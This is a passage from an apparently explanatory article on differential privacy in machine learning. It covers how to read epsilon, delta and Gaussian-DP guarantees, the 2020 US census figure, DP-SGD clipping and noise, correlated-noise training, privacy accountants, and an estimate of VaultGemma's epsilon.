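Here α is the false positive rate, Φ is the normal distribution function from the formula for δ, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For a false positive rate of 1%, the attacker has to set the cut-off at 2.33, because a draw from the distribution with mean 0 exceeds 2.33 1% of the time. If μ is 1, a draw from the other distribution exceeds 2.33 when it is more than 1.33 above its mean, which happens 9.2% of the time. So no test with a 1% false positive rate can have a true positive rate above 9.2%.

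Adding Gaussian noise to a quantity gives exactly this guarantee, with the same μ as in the formula for δ. For the noisy count, μ is 0.25, so the best test identifies 1.9% of members at a 1% false positive rate.

### What a single pair hides

The trade-off curve and the full list of valid (ε, δ) pairs contain the same information, but people usually publish only one pair. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, list the μ of a Gaussian mechanism for common pairs. Their values show how much a reader loses by knowing only the pair, here with δ = 10⁻⁵ and a false positive rate of 1%:

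| ε | μ | Highest TPR, from the pair alone | Highest TPR, from the full Gaussian curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 0.27 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 7.4% | 3.4% |
| 4 | 0.92 | 55% | 8.0% |
| 8 | 1.67 | 99.97% | 26% |

The difference arises because very different mechanisms can have the same ε and δ. If the question is whether your record is in the data, randomised response with ε = 8 gives the true answer 99.97% of the time. Someone who knows only that a model has an ε of 8 cannot rule out a mechanism like this. Noisy training, by contrast, spreads its privacy loss over thousands of small steps, and a total loss close to 8 is extremely rare.

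Gomez and colleagues examined another group's image classifier, trained with DP-SGD, the standard method of noisy training, and reported at ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. At a false positive rate of 10%, the full trade-off curve limits an attacker's true positive rate to 61%, while ε and δ alone would allow 99.95%. The curve is almost exactly that of μ-GDP with μ = 1.57. At that μ, if your record is in the data, the median privacy loss is about 1.2. An attacker who starts out 50% sure that your record is in the data would typically end up about 77% sure, and would end up more than 99% sure in about 1.6% of runs. This is a real loss of deniability, but much less than ε = 8 allows, since under that bound the attacker could become 99.97% sure.

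An (ε, δ) pair can also mislead people who compare two models. A Gaussian mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ is more private than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵, because its μ is lower (1.26 versus 1.31).

### The 2020 US census

The US Census Bureau announced an ε of 19.61 for the 2020 redistricting data, which critics took as a sign of weak protection. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (Terada, Ito and colleagues, 2026) traces where the number came from. The Bureau measured privacy loss with zero-concentrated differential privacy, a variant that limits the whole distribution of the loss through one number, ρ. It converted ρ to ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ separately for the data on people (17.14) and on housing units (2.47), and its press release added the two. Adding the ρ values before converting gives an ε of 17.44. Either ε would allow a test with a 1% false positive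 rate to find more than 99.9999% of its targets.

Terada and colleagues instead calculated the limits directly from the total ρ of 2.63. Because the Bureau's neighbouring datasets differ in the contents of one record, not in its presence, the test here tries to detect which of two versions of a record the Bureau used. They then found the pure ε that would give the same limit at each false positive rate, which statisticians call the significance level:

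| False positive rate | Highest TPR, from ρ | Pure ε with the same limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70% | 4.25 |
| 5% | 95% | 2.94 |
| 10% | 96% | 3.18 |

Each ε in this table applies only at its own false positive rate, so the release does not satisfy pure differential privacy with ε = 4.25. The limits are somewhat pessimistic because they cover every mechanism with the same ρ. Kifer and colleagues simulated the Bureau's noise with a million draws for each version of a record. The best test found 49%, 74% and 84% of its targets at the three false positive rates.

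The published 19.61 therefore greatly overstated what an attacker could do. Still, a test that is right about half the time with 1% false alarms leaves limited deniability. That test assumes an attacker who knows everyone else's record and must choose between two versions of yours that differ in as many of the noisy counts as possible. Kifer and colleagues note that the protection can be stronger for narrower questions, such as which block within a neighbourhood someone lives in. The guarantee does not cover figures the Bureau published without noise, including each state's population.

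### Should people report epsilon, mu or the whole curve?

Many existing guidelines and comparisons use ε, which can be read directly as a limit on the odds. The 12 experts interviewed for *We Need a Standard* (Dibia, Lu and colleagues, 2025) agreed that organisations should disclose ε, δ and the privacy unit. However, an ε with a small δ can badly overstate the risk, as in the census. It also depends on the chosen δ, so a publisher can report a smaller ε by choosing a larger δ. Finally, an (ε, δ) pair with δ above 0 cannot show that total failures are impossible, even when the noise is Gaussian and they are impossible.

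Gomez and colleagues propose reporting μ, calculated so that the μ-GDP curve never overstates the protection. One number then describes the whole curve, and people can compare it across datasets without choosing a δ. They found that the fit is close for DP-SGD if σ is at least 2 and training lasts at least 400 steps. The fit can be poor for other mechanisms. Two-coin randomised response needs a μ of 1.35, which would allow a true positive rate of 16% at a false positive rate of 1%, although the actual maximum is 3%. A mechanism that sometimes publishes a record outright has no finite μ.

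Matching μ to a familiar ε is also hard. Pure differential privacy limits the ratio of true to false positive rates to e^ε at every false positive rate, but under μ-GDP the maximum ratio keeps growing as false positives become rarer. Kulynych and Honkela calculate that with μ = 1 it can reach 9 at a false positive rate of 1% and 55 at 0.001%. They suggest μ = ε/5 as a cautious general conversion, or ε/3 for people who can ignore rare events.

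Terada and colleagues show that choosing between ε and μ can reverse which of two mechanisms looks more private. They added Laplace noise and Gaussian noise with the same variance to a quantity with a sensitivity of 1. The Laplace version looks much more private by ε, with a value of 1 against 4.49 (at δ = 10⁻¹⁰) for the Gaussian version, but less private by μ, with 1.03 against 0.71. The curves cross, so which version is more private depends on the false positive rate. At a rate of 1%, the best test finds 2.7% of members with Laplace noise and 5.3% with Gaussian noise, but at 50% it finds 82% and 76%.

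Publishing the whole curve avoids these distortions, but a curve is harder to explain, set as a legal limit or rank against another curve. Terada and colleagues instead propose an equivalent ε for a stated false positive rate, which is easy to read and adds no distortion at that rate. But it varies with the rate, and it can't be used to calculate the total privacy loss over several releases, so people would still need the original guarantee.

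*How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (2025) argues that the guarantees fail to hold for large ε, so people have to test the protection afterwards. The inequality is true for any ε, but the paper is right that a limit of 99.97% rules out almost nothing. A single (ε, δ) pair with ε = 8 gives little reason for confidence without the curve or a test.

### Facts that do not depend on your record

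Whatever the value of ε, people can still use a model to learn general facts that apply to you, such as the effect of smoking on the lungs. In Kasiviswanathan and Smith's example, a health insurer raises a smoker's premium because of a clinical study of smoking, whether or not she took part in it.

Kifer and colleagues give the example of the first Cancer Prevention Study, which followed volunteers until 1972 and established the link between smoking and cancer. Anyone who sees a chain smoker born in 1990 can use its results to infer that the smoker has a high risk of lung cancer. The inference is unwelcome and may cost the smoker money, but the study cannot have breached the privacy of someone who was not yet born. If every such inference counted as a breach, no study could teach anything useful without breaching privacy.

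Differential privacy therefore compares what an attacker concludes from the output with what they would have concluded if your record had not contributed, rather than with what they believed before seeing the output. Suppose other people's records would lead the insurer to put Alice's chance of lung disease at 15%. Kifer and colleagues proved that under pure differential privacy, using her record can change this probability by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 0.1, the insurer's figure stays between 13.6% and 16.6%.

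An attacker's odds that you joined a study can rise by far more than e^ε if your participation is correlated with other people's. Suppose the attacker knows that the 500 people in your village either all joined or all stayed out. A noisy count of participants from the village can then reveal that you joined, even with a small ε. The e^ε limit on the odds doesn't apply here because it assumes that the attacker's beliefs about the other records don't depend on whether yours is present. But the count would have been almost the same if the study had dropped your record, because it would still have included the other 499 villagers.

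## How is noise added during training?

The standard method of private training is DP-SGD, a modified form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which trains a model on randomly chosen batches of examples. At every step, DP-SGD shortens each example's gradient if it exceeds a set length, then adds Gaussian noise to the sum of the gradients.

In 2013, Shuang Song, Kamalika Chaudhuri and Anand Sarwate published a private version of SGD that added noise to gradients computed on small, non-overlapping batches. In *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (2014), Bassily, Smith and Thakurta instead drew one record at random at each step and allowed repeats. An outsider then doesn't know which steps used your record, which protects privacy well enough to allow N² steps for N records, or 100 million steps for 10,000 records. They didn't clip gradients because they assumed that none could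 exceed a known length. They also assumed that the loss was convex, meaning that any local minimum is also a global minimum.

Neural networks satisfy neither assumption, so Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, clipped the gradients to a maximum length. They also found a much tighter bound on the total privacy loss over many steps, which made the method practical.

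### The algorithm

Before training, the developer chooses a clipping norm C, a noise multiplier σ and an expected batch size B. Each step then goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch at random, including each of the N examples independently with probability q = B/N.
2. Compute the gradient separately for each example in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient. If its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is above C, scale it down to C without changing its direction.
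4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σC to every coordinate of the sum.
6. Divide the result by B.
7. Move the parameters a small distance against the result.

The number of examples drawn varies between training steps, but step 6 always divides by the same B, because the actual number depends on whether your record was drawn.

Suppose a model has only two parameters, C and σ are both 1, and a batch contains four examples:

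| Example | Gradient | Length | Clipped gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| 2 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | (0.5, 0) |
| 3 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, 0.4) |
| 4 | (−30, 40) | 50 | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| Sum | (−28.6, 41.2) | | (0.8, 2.0) |

Without clipping, the gradient from Example 4 would determine the sum almost alone. Clipping multiplies it by 1/50 and leaves the other three gradients unchanged. If the noise drawn is (0.7, −1.2), the noisy sum is (1.5, 0.8), and dividing by 4 gives (0.375, 0.2). With a learning rate of 0.1, which scales the update, the first parameter falls by 0.0375 and the second by 0.02.

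If example 4 had not been in the data, the clipped sum would have been (1.4, 1.2). The difference is (−0.6, 0.8), which is example 4's clipped gradient and has a length of 1. Adding or removing any example changes the sum by that example's clipped gradient, which is never longer than C. The sensitivity of the sum is therefore C, whatever the data. Replacing one example with another can change the sum by up to 2C, if the two gradients point in opposite directions.

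Ordinary training often clips gradients too, for stability, but it usually clips the average gradient instead of each example's, which would not protect example 4. The unclipped average is (−7.15, 10.3), and clipping it to length 1 gives (−0.57, 0.82), which points in almost exactly the same direction as the outlier. Removing example 4 would move the clipped average by about 1.06, while clipping each example separately limits the change in the average to C/B, or 0.25.

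### Why the noise goes into the gradients

Noise is added during training because nobody has a useful bound on the sensitivity of a neural network's final parameters, meaning how far one example can move them. A small change early in training can lead to quite a different model. Adding noise once, to the finished parameters, would be simpler, but the amount of noise depends on the sensitivity. Abadi and colleagues rejected this approach because noise large enough for the worst case would make the model useless.

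Adding noise to the parameters after training works for some simpler models. If the loss curves upwards by at least some minimum amount in every direction, one record can move the best parameters only a short way, and a data holder can calculate how far. Wu, Li and colleagues (2016) proposed this method in *Bolt-on Differential Privacy for Scalable Stochastic Gradient Descent-based Analytics* because it leaves the training software unchanged.

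When noise is added to the gradients, the sensitivity of each step is known, but your record also has an indirect influence. If it was in the first batch, it slightly changed the parameters, and so changed every later gradient, including those from other people's records. This does not weaken the guarantee, because anyone who knows the noisy gradient from step 1 can calculate the parameters that result from it. The analysis of step 2 can therefore take those parameters as given and measure only what your record adds to the new sum. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) gives the general theorem, which holds for Gaussian noise but not for every mechanism.

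The guarantee for the whole run covers all the noisy gradients and every intermediate version of the model, as well as the final one. An attacker who sees only the final model has much less information, but the standard analysis does not account for this.

### Adam and other optimisers

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Language models usually need a more elaborate rule than plain gradient descent, and Adam is a common choice. It keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and another of the squared gradient, then divides the first by the square root of the second, which gives each parameter its own step size.

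Adam can replace step 7 without changing ε or δ. It computes its running averages from noisy gradients that are already private, so the post-processing rule applies. The developer can also add momentum or change the learning rate on a fixed schedule. The only condition is that the optimiser never uses the raw gradients. The version with Adam is called DP-Adam, and McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) used it throughout their experiments in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*.

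Adaptive optimisers may be preferable to DP-SGD when ε is small. *Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings* (Monzio Compagnoni, Stanghellini and colleagues, 2026) compares DP-SGD with a simple relative of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient coordinate. It finds that, with all settings fixed, DP-SGD's final error grows in proportion to 1/ε², and concludes that adaptive methods work better under strong privacy.

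### The noise multiplier and the noise-batch ratio

The clipping norm C does not affect the privacy guarantee, because the sensitivity and the noise are both proportional to it. A single step that is certain to include your record is μ-GDP with μ = 1/σ, where σ is the noise multiplier. The ε of a whole run depends on σ, the sampling rate q and the number of steps T.

How well the model learns depends more on the noise in the average gradient, which is used to update the parameters. This noise has a standard deviation of σC/B. Dividing by C gives the noise-batch ratio, σ/B. The ratio is 0.25 in the example with four gradients, where the noise is about as large as the signal. With a batch as large as VaultGemma's, about 518,000 sequences, a σ of 1 would give a ratio of about two in a million.

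The gradient also varies by chance because each batch is a sample of the data. McKenna and colleagues note that the added noise usually outweighs this variation, so the ratio captures most of privacy's effect on a training step. They therefore saved computing time by training their models on batches of only 1,024 examples, with ratios from about 0.016 down to about one in ten million, and treating each result as a prediction for any larger batch with the same ratio. They acknowledge that this may understate the benefit of large batches.

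### The cost of per-example gradients

Ordinary training works backwards through the network once for the whole batch, which gives the sum of the examples' gradients without computing each one separately. DP-SGD must measure the length of every example's gradient before adding them up. For a model with a billion parameters, one gradient takes about 4 gigabytes at the usual precision, so holding 100 of them takes 400 gigabytes. Computing them one at a time avoids this but leaves most of the processor idle.

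The usual compromise is microbatching, in which the computer processes a few examples at a time, clips each example's gradient, adds the clipped gradients to a running total and discards them before moving on. Abadi and colleagues already distinguished the large group of examples, where training adds noise once to their summed gradients, from the smaller groups that fit in memory.

Ghost clipping avoids storing each example's gradient. In a simple layer, the length of an example's gradient is the product of the lengths of two vectors that training computes anyway. The computer can therefore work out all the lengths, scale each example's loss accordingly, and run a second backward pass to get the clipped sum. *JAX-Privacy* (McKenna, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google library that deliberately avoids this technique because it needs special code for each type of layer, usually takes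 two backward passes, and is hard to check. The library instead relies on microbatching, with a setting for how many examples to process at once. Google used the library to train VaultGemma.

Opacus, a library for the PyTorch framework, attaches extra code to each layer of the network, which calculates the separate gradients during the normal backward pass. The JAX-Privacy developers timed both libraries against ordinary training in the same framework, on one consumer graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory. These are the speeds for models of about 10 million parameters:

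| Type of model | JAX-Privacy, as a share of ordinary JAX speed | Opacus, as a share of ordinary PyTorch speed |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network (images) | 48% | 10% |
| State space model (sequences) | 100% | 14% |
| Transformer (sequences) | 75% | 64% |

The developers of one of the two libraries ran this comparison with default settings and fairly basic models, so results may differ with other set-ups. Still, the slowdown can range from none to tenfold, depending on the model and the software.

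The calculation of ε usually assumes that developers draw each batch at random. Many instead shuffle the data and work through it, because training software works best with fixed-size batches that it can read from disk in order. McKenna and colleagues warn that shuffling invalidates a guarantee calculated on that assumption. Their library draws random batches and pads them to a standard size with dummy examples that have no effect on training.

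Mistakes in private training are easy to miss. For example, if a bug leaves out some of the noise, the model trains smoothly and becomes more accurate. As one safeguard, the clipping function in JAX-Privacy also returns the sensitivity of its result, so that the noise can be scaled to match.

### Choosing the clipping norm

A small clipping threshold C shrinks most gradients, especially long ones. A large C leaves most gradients unchanged but adds more noise, because the noise is proportional to C. Developers often try several values of C, and each trial on the private data uses some of the privacy budget, which is the total ε they allow.

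Normalised clipping makes the choice of C matter less. It clips each gradient and then divides it by C, so no gradient is longer than 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of σ, whatever the value of C. If C is 0.5 in the example with four gradients, the normalised gradients are (0.6, 0.8), (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8), all of length 1. Any smaller C would give the same result. With ordinary clipping, halving C would also halve each step, so the developer would have to adjust the learning rate. McKenna and colleagues used normalised clipping with C = 1 in their work on scaling laws and checked that this clipped most gradients.

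Gradient lengths change during training, so adaptive methods adjust the clipping threshold C as it proceeds. An early version, from 2019, raises or lowers C so that about half of the gradients are clipped. The share of clipped gradients depends on the private data, so the algorithm has to add noise to it and count it against the privacy budget, which leaves less of the budget for the gradients.

*SlaClip* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the distribution of gradient lengths without using any extra privacy budget. It adds a few coordinates to the gradients that record roughly how long each gradient was. A gradient of length 0.6C, for example, can take extra coordinates with a combined length of up to 0.8C before its total length exceeds C, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. SlaClip sums the extra coordinates over the batch, with the same noise as every other coordinate, and uses the resulting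 approximate distribution to set the next C. Because the extended gradients are still no longer than C, Zou and colleagues can claim exactly the same privacy guarantee as for plain DP-SGD. In their tests, SlaClip ranked first or second in accuracy among the private methods in every setting.

Other methods change the shape of the clipping limit as well as its size. AdaClip, which *DP-MacAdam* (2026) combines with adaptive momentum, subtracts a running estimate of the average gradient and divides each coordinate by an estimate of how much it varies. It clips and adds noise on this scale, then converts back, so coordinates that hardly vary receive little noise. *GeoClip* (Gilani, Tasnim and colleagues, 2025) also accounts for how coordinates vary together. It learns the shape from gradients that already contain noise, so this uses no extra privacy budget.

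Methods that use raw statistics need more care. In *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues (2025) trained a controller that sets the clipping norms and σ during fine-tuning. Its inputs include the exact loss of each batch and the exact quartiles of the gradient lengths, but the privacy calculation counts only the noisy gradients. The reported ε therefore does not seem to cover what the controller's choices reveal about the data.

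The clipping norm can also differ between people. *INO-SGD* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) discusses methods that give each data owner a separate ε, either by clipping gradients to a smaller norm for owners who need stronger privacy or by sampling those owners' records less often.

### Noise that cancels earlier noise

In plain gradient descent, the final parameters depend on the sum of all the noisy gradients. If the noise in each step is independent, the noise in the sum after T steps has a standard deviation √T times that of a single step. The main alternative to DP-SGD adds noise that partly cancels the noise of earlier steps.

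Call the clipped sums of gradients in three successive steps g₁, g₂ and g₃, and the fresh noise in each step z₁, z₂ and z₃. A simple scheme takes back half of the previous step's noise each time:

- step 1 uses g₁ + z₁
- step 2 uses g₂ + z₂ − ½z₁
- step 3 uses g₃ + z₃ − ½z₂

Some training methods cancel part of the noise from one step at the next. Suppose each step adds fresh noise z to the gradient g and subtracts half of the previous step's fresh noise. The first three updates are then g₁ + z₁, g₂ + z₂ − ½z₁ and g₃ + z₃ − ½z₂, which add up to g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + ½z₁ + ½z₂ + z₃. If z₁ pushed a parameter 2 units too far, subtracting ½z₁ at step 2 moves it back by 1.

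The cancellation has a price, because an attacker can undo it. Adding half of the step 1 result to the step 2 result removes z₁ and leaves g₂ + ½g₁ + z₂. So an example from step 1 shows up again in step 2 at half strength, and by the same method in step 3 at a quarter strength, each time with different noise. Its total effect has a length of up to C × √(1 + ¼ + 1/16), or about 1.15C. To give the same guarantee, the fresh noise has to be 1.15 times as large as in DP-SGD. The noise in the running sum, in units of σC, is then:

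| | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.73 |
| Half of the previous noise cancelled | 1.15 | 1.28 | 1.40 |

Each gradient is noisier than with independent noise, but from step 2 onwards the running sum is more accurate. In a 40-step simulation by Pillutla and colleagues, a better-chosen scheme raised the typical error in a single gradient from 1.10 to 1.70 but lowered the error in the running sum from 6.02 to 2.34.

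Cancelling part of the previous step's noise helps more the longer training runs. Over 10,000 steps, cancelling 99% of it at each step leaves a final error about a tenth as large as with independent noise. Cancelling all of it would not help, because every example would then show up again at full strength in every later step.

The more general version cancels noise from many earlier steps, not just the last one. A matrix, or table, of ones and zeros describes how the gradients add up to running sums. Researchers factor it into a product of two matrices and search for the pair with the smallest error. The first matrix determines how often and how strongly each example shows up, and so how much noise the guarantee needs. The second determines how that noise enters the sums. Papers call this approach matrix factorisation or DP-FTRL, after "follow the regularised leader", an older algorithm that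 calculates the parameters from the running sum of past gradients.

Choquette-Choo, Pillutla and colleagues proved in *Correlated Noise Provably Beats Independent Noise for Differentially Private Learning* (2023) that the advantage of correlated noise also holds for learning itself, not just for sums. They gave exact results for linear regression, where the size of the advantage depends on the data, including roughly how many directions the data vary substantially in.

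The figures above assume that each example is used only once and that the attacker knows which step used it. If examples are reused in later passes, their effects add up and the method needs more noise. DP-SGD also gains privacy from its random batches, which hide when a record was used. This helps most when σ is large, so independent noise with random batches tends to do better when ε is small. Correlated noise tends to do better when ε is larger or random batches are impossible. Some newer schemes correlate noise over only a limited number of steps so they can also benefit from random batches.

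When phones train a shared model on their users' data, random batches are often impossible because a phone may take part only when it is idle and charging. Google used correlated noise in this setting to train what it described as the first production neural network trained directly on user data and announced with a formal differential privacy guarantee.

Correlated noise also takes up memory. In the most general scheme, each step needs the noise from every earlier step, and storing it for 100,000 steps and a billion parameters would take about 400 terabytes. Practical versions restrict the pattern of cancellation so that the computer keeps only a few lists of past noise, each with one number per parameter.

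## How is epsilon computed for a whole training run?

Each step of DP-SGD can reveal a little about the examples in its batch, and training repeats the step thousands of times. A privacy accountant is a procedure that computes the ε and δ of a whole run from the noise multiplier σ, the sampling rate q and the number of steps T. The total grows with every step, but much more slowly if an attacker doesn't know which steps used a given record.

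### Adding up the steps

Each step multiplies the attacker's odds by e raised to that step's privacy loss, so the loss of the whole run is the sum of the losses of its steps. *Computing Tight Differential Privacy Guarantees Using FFT* (2019) proves this. Researchers call this composition, and Steinke's *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) calls it the most important property of differential privacy. The simplest bound, basic composition, assumes the worst-case privacy loss at every step. If each of T steps has an ε of ε₀, the total ε is at most T × ε₀, and the δs also add up.

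Basic composition usually overstates the privacy loss by a wide margin. Suppose someone answers the same sensitive question 10,000 times by randomised response with ε₀ = 0.01, so that each answer is true with a probability of 50.25%. Basic composition gives a total ε of 100, but the loss reaches 100 only if all 10,000 answers are true. Each true answer adds 0.01 to the loss and each false one subtracts 0.01, so most of them cancel. On average there are 50 more true answers than false ones, so the loss averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1.

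In 2010 Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan turned this cancellation into the advanced composition theorem. At the price of a small extra δ′, the total is at most

ε = ε₀√(2T ln(1/δ′)) + Tε₀(e^ε₀ − 1)

With δ′ = 10⁻⁶, the 10,000 answers have an ε of 6.3 instead of 100. The first term accounts for 5.3 of this and grows with the square root of T, so four times as many answers would only double it. The second term grows in proportion to T but is small when ε₀ is small.

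With Gaussian noise, if your record is certain to be included in all T steps and each step has a μ of 1/σ, the total μ is exactly √T/σ.

### Hiding in random batches

Researchers call DP-SGD's way of drawing batches, with an independent chance q for each example, Poisson sampling. If your record is in the dataset, it still misses a given batch with probability 1 − q, and then the output has the same distribution as it would without you. With probability q your record is in the batch, and an output can be up to e^ε times as probable as without you. On average, the ratio is at most 1 − q + q·e^ε, so the ε of the step falls to

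ε′ = ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1))

and δ falls to qδ. This effect is known as privacy amplification by subsampling. If a researcher secretly picks 1% of people for the two-coin survey, where e^ε is 3, the ratio falls to 1.02 and ε falls from 1.1 to 0.02.

Amplification works best when each step is already fairly private. With q = 1%, it reduces a step's ε from 1 to 0.017, but only from 5 to 0.91 and from 10 to 5.4. At ε = 10, an output can be 22,000 times as probable with your record in the batch as without it. Such an output is strong evidence that your record was in the training data, even though the record had only a 1% chance of being in the batch.

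Random batches cannot fully replace noise. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, proved that if σ is below 1/√(2 ln M) for one pass over shuffled data in M steps, some membership test has low error rates. For 10,000 steps, the threshold is a σ of 0.23. Below it, some test has false positive and false negative rates of 27% or less, which implies an ε of about 1 or more. For 100,000 steps, the threshold falls only to 0.21. The same limit holds for Poisson sampling up to a constant factor.

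### What the accountants track

The advanced composition theorem uses only the largest possible privacy loss of each step. Privacy accountants use more information about how that loss is distributed, so they compute a smaller total epsilon for the same noise.

Abadi and colleagues introduced the moments accountant along with DP-SGD. For a range of positive numbers λ, it computes the logarithm of the average of e^(λL), where L is the privacy loss of one step. These logarithms add up over the steps. If K(λ) is their total, a standard inequality about averages shows that

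δ ≤ e^(K(λ) − λε)

for every λ, and the accountant uses the λ that gives the best result. A large λ gives more weight to rare, large losses.

Rényi differential privacy, which Ilya Mironov proposed in 2017, defines privacy using the same averages. It bounds K(λ)/λ for each order α = λ + 1, so people can add up the bounds from different kinds of mechanism, then convert the total to ε and δ.

The averages limit how often large losses can occur but don't give the exact frequency. Numerical accountants work with the whole privacy loss distribution (PLD) of a step. The software divides the possible losses into narrow ranges and stores the probability of each. To find the distribution for two steps, it combines every possible loss in one step with every possible loss in the other. Doing this 100,000 times would be slow, but the fast Fourier transform (FFT) turns the combining into multiplication,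 so the software can raise each transformed number to the power T. It rounds every loss up so that ε is never too small. *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy* (2021), by Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz, describes one such open-source accountant. Sarwate and colleagues list several and also describe a newer type, the saddle-point accountant, which reshapes the loss distribution before approximating it with a normal curve.

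For the 10,000 randomised answers, the methods give these totals:

| Method | What it tracks | Total ε at δ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Basic composition | The largest loss in each step | 100 |
| Advanced composition | The largest loss in each step, allowing for cancellation | 6.3 |
| Moments accountant or Rényi differential privacy | Averages of e^(λL) | 5.8 |
| Numerical accountant | The whole loss distribution | 4.9 |

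A sharper rule for converting Rényi bounds reduces the 5.8 to about 5.2. The difference between accounting methods can be larger for DP-SGD. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) reports an ε of 3.43 with Rényi differential privacy and 1.96 with a numerical accountant, for one pass over the data in 10,000 steps with σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶. The noise is the same in both cases, so the smaller ε is the more accurate figure.

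A numerical accountant needs the worst-case pair of distributions that a step could produce. These distributions are one-dimensional even if the gradient has a billion entries, because the noise is equally strong in every direction and the attacker only needs to look along the direction of your gradient. Measured in units of C, the result in that direction is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ if your record is absent. If your record is in the dataset, the mean is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. The accountant compares the two distributions in both orders and keeps the larger δ.

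Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Meenatchi Sundaram Muthu Selva Annamalai that keeping the intermediate steps secret doesn't generally allow a smaller total epsilon for non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks.

### Working out VaultGemma's epsilon

*VaultGemma* reports an ε of at most 2.0 at δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Google's team computed this with a numerical accountant, using a noise multiplier σ of 0.614, a batch size B of 517,989 and T = 100,000 training steps. The team didn't publish the number of training sequences, N, or its intermediate calculations, so the calculation below is an independent estimate. Dividing 13 trillion tokens into sequences of 1,024 gives an N of about 12.7 billion. The sampling rate q = B/N is then about 4.1 × 10⁻⁵, and each sequence was used about four times on average.

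Random sampling lowered ε considerably. If the team had used each sequence exactly four times, in batches known to the attacker, μ would have been √4/0.614, or 3.3, which corresponds to an ε of about 25 at the same δ.

For Poisson sampling, *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) gives a simple approximation for the whole run:

μ ≈ q√(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1))

When σ is large, this is close to q√T/σ, which is q times the μ without sampling. When σ is small, e^(1/σ²) grows quickly and amplification weakens. For VaultGemma, q√T is 0.0129 and the square root of e^(1/σ²) − 1 is 3.63, so μ is about 0.047. At δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, ε is then about 0.26, roughly an eighth of the reported limit.

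The formula is too optimistic because it treats the total privacy loss as normally distributed. It relies on a central limit theorem, by which the sum of many small independent quantities is nearly normal. This approximation is accurate in the middle of the distribution but not in the far tail, which a δ this small depends on.

Consider a single step in which the result in the direction of your gradient is x. The privacy loss is

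ln(1 − q + q·e^((2x − 1)/(2σ²)))

If your record is in the batch and the noise is zero, x is 1 and the loss is about 0.0001. If the noise is instead 5.7 standard deviations above zero, the loss from that one step is 1. With your record in the data, the probability that at least one of the 100,000 steps has a loss above 1 is about three in 100 million, or about 270 times δ. A normal distribution with μ = 0.047 would put the probability of a total loss above 1 at around 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

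The theorem's error bound is also too large for the formula to support such a small δ. In *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019), Dong, Roth and Su give a bound on the error in the false positive and false negative rates that is at least 0.56/√T, where T is the number of steps. For 100,000 steps, the bound is at least about 0.002, or 16 million times VaultGemma's δ.

A better estimate assumes that any large total loss comes from one unlucky step. It multiplies the δ of a single step by T, which gives 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ when ε is about 1.7. In Chua and colleagues' example with 10,000 steps, this method gives an ε of 1.94, close to the accountant's 1.96, while the simple formula gives only 0.28. For VaultGemma, the gap between 1.7 and 2.0 may come from the inferred N. If the dataset had about 9.5 billion sequences instead of 12.7 billion, q would be larger and the estimate would be 2.0.

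### Shuffled data, but figures for random sampling

Accountants usually assume Poisson sampling, but most training code shuffles the dataset and cuts it into equal-sized batches because that is easier to implement. Abadi and colleagues did this in 2016 and wrote that they assumed independent sampling for ease of analysis. A 2023 survey by Natalia Ponomareva and colleagues called it common, though inaccurate, to train on shuffled batches and compute epsilon as if they were Poisson sampled.

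Chua and colleagues showed how much ε can differ between Poisson sampling and shuffling. They used zero-out neighbours, which are datasets that differ only in that one record is replaced by a blank with a gradient of zero. This keeps the datasets the same size, which shuffling into equal batches requires. In the example with σ = 0.5, ε is below 1.96 for Poisson sampling but above 10.99 for shuffling. Using the data in a fixed order known to the attacker would give 11.00, so shuffling adds almost no protection here. With σ = 1.3, ε is below 0.031 for Poisson sampling and above 0.26 for shuffling.

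Shuffling protects less than Poisson sampling because the other records can help an attacker find the batch that contains yours. In the worst case that Chua and colleagues constructed, every other record lowers its batch's sum by 1 and yours raises it by 1. All batches are the same size, so before noise they have the same sum, except that the batch with your record is higher by 2, or by 1 if a blank has replaced your record. The attacker can therefore look for the unusual batch. With Poisson sampling, batch sizes vary at random, so an unusual sum is little help in finding your record's batch.

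For a large enough ε, the comparison reverses and shuffling has the smaller δ, because it uses each example exactly once per pass while Poisson sampling can draw the same example several times. But developers who shuffle their data and report a small ε calculated for Poisson sampling may be claiming far more protection than shuffling provides. In tests that gave the attacker the most power, *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) measured more leakage from models trained with shuffled data than the Poisson guarantee allows.

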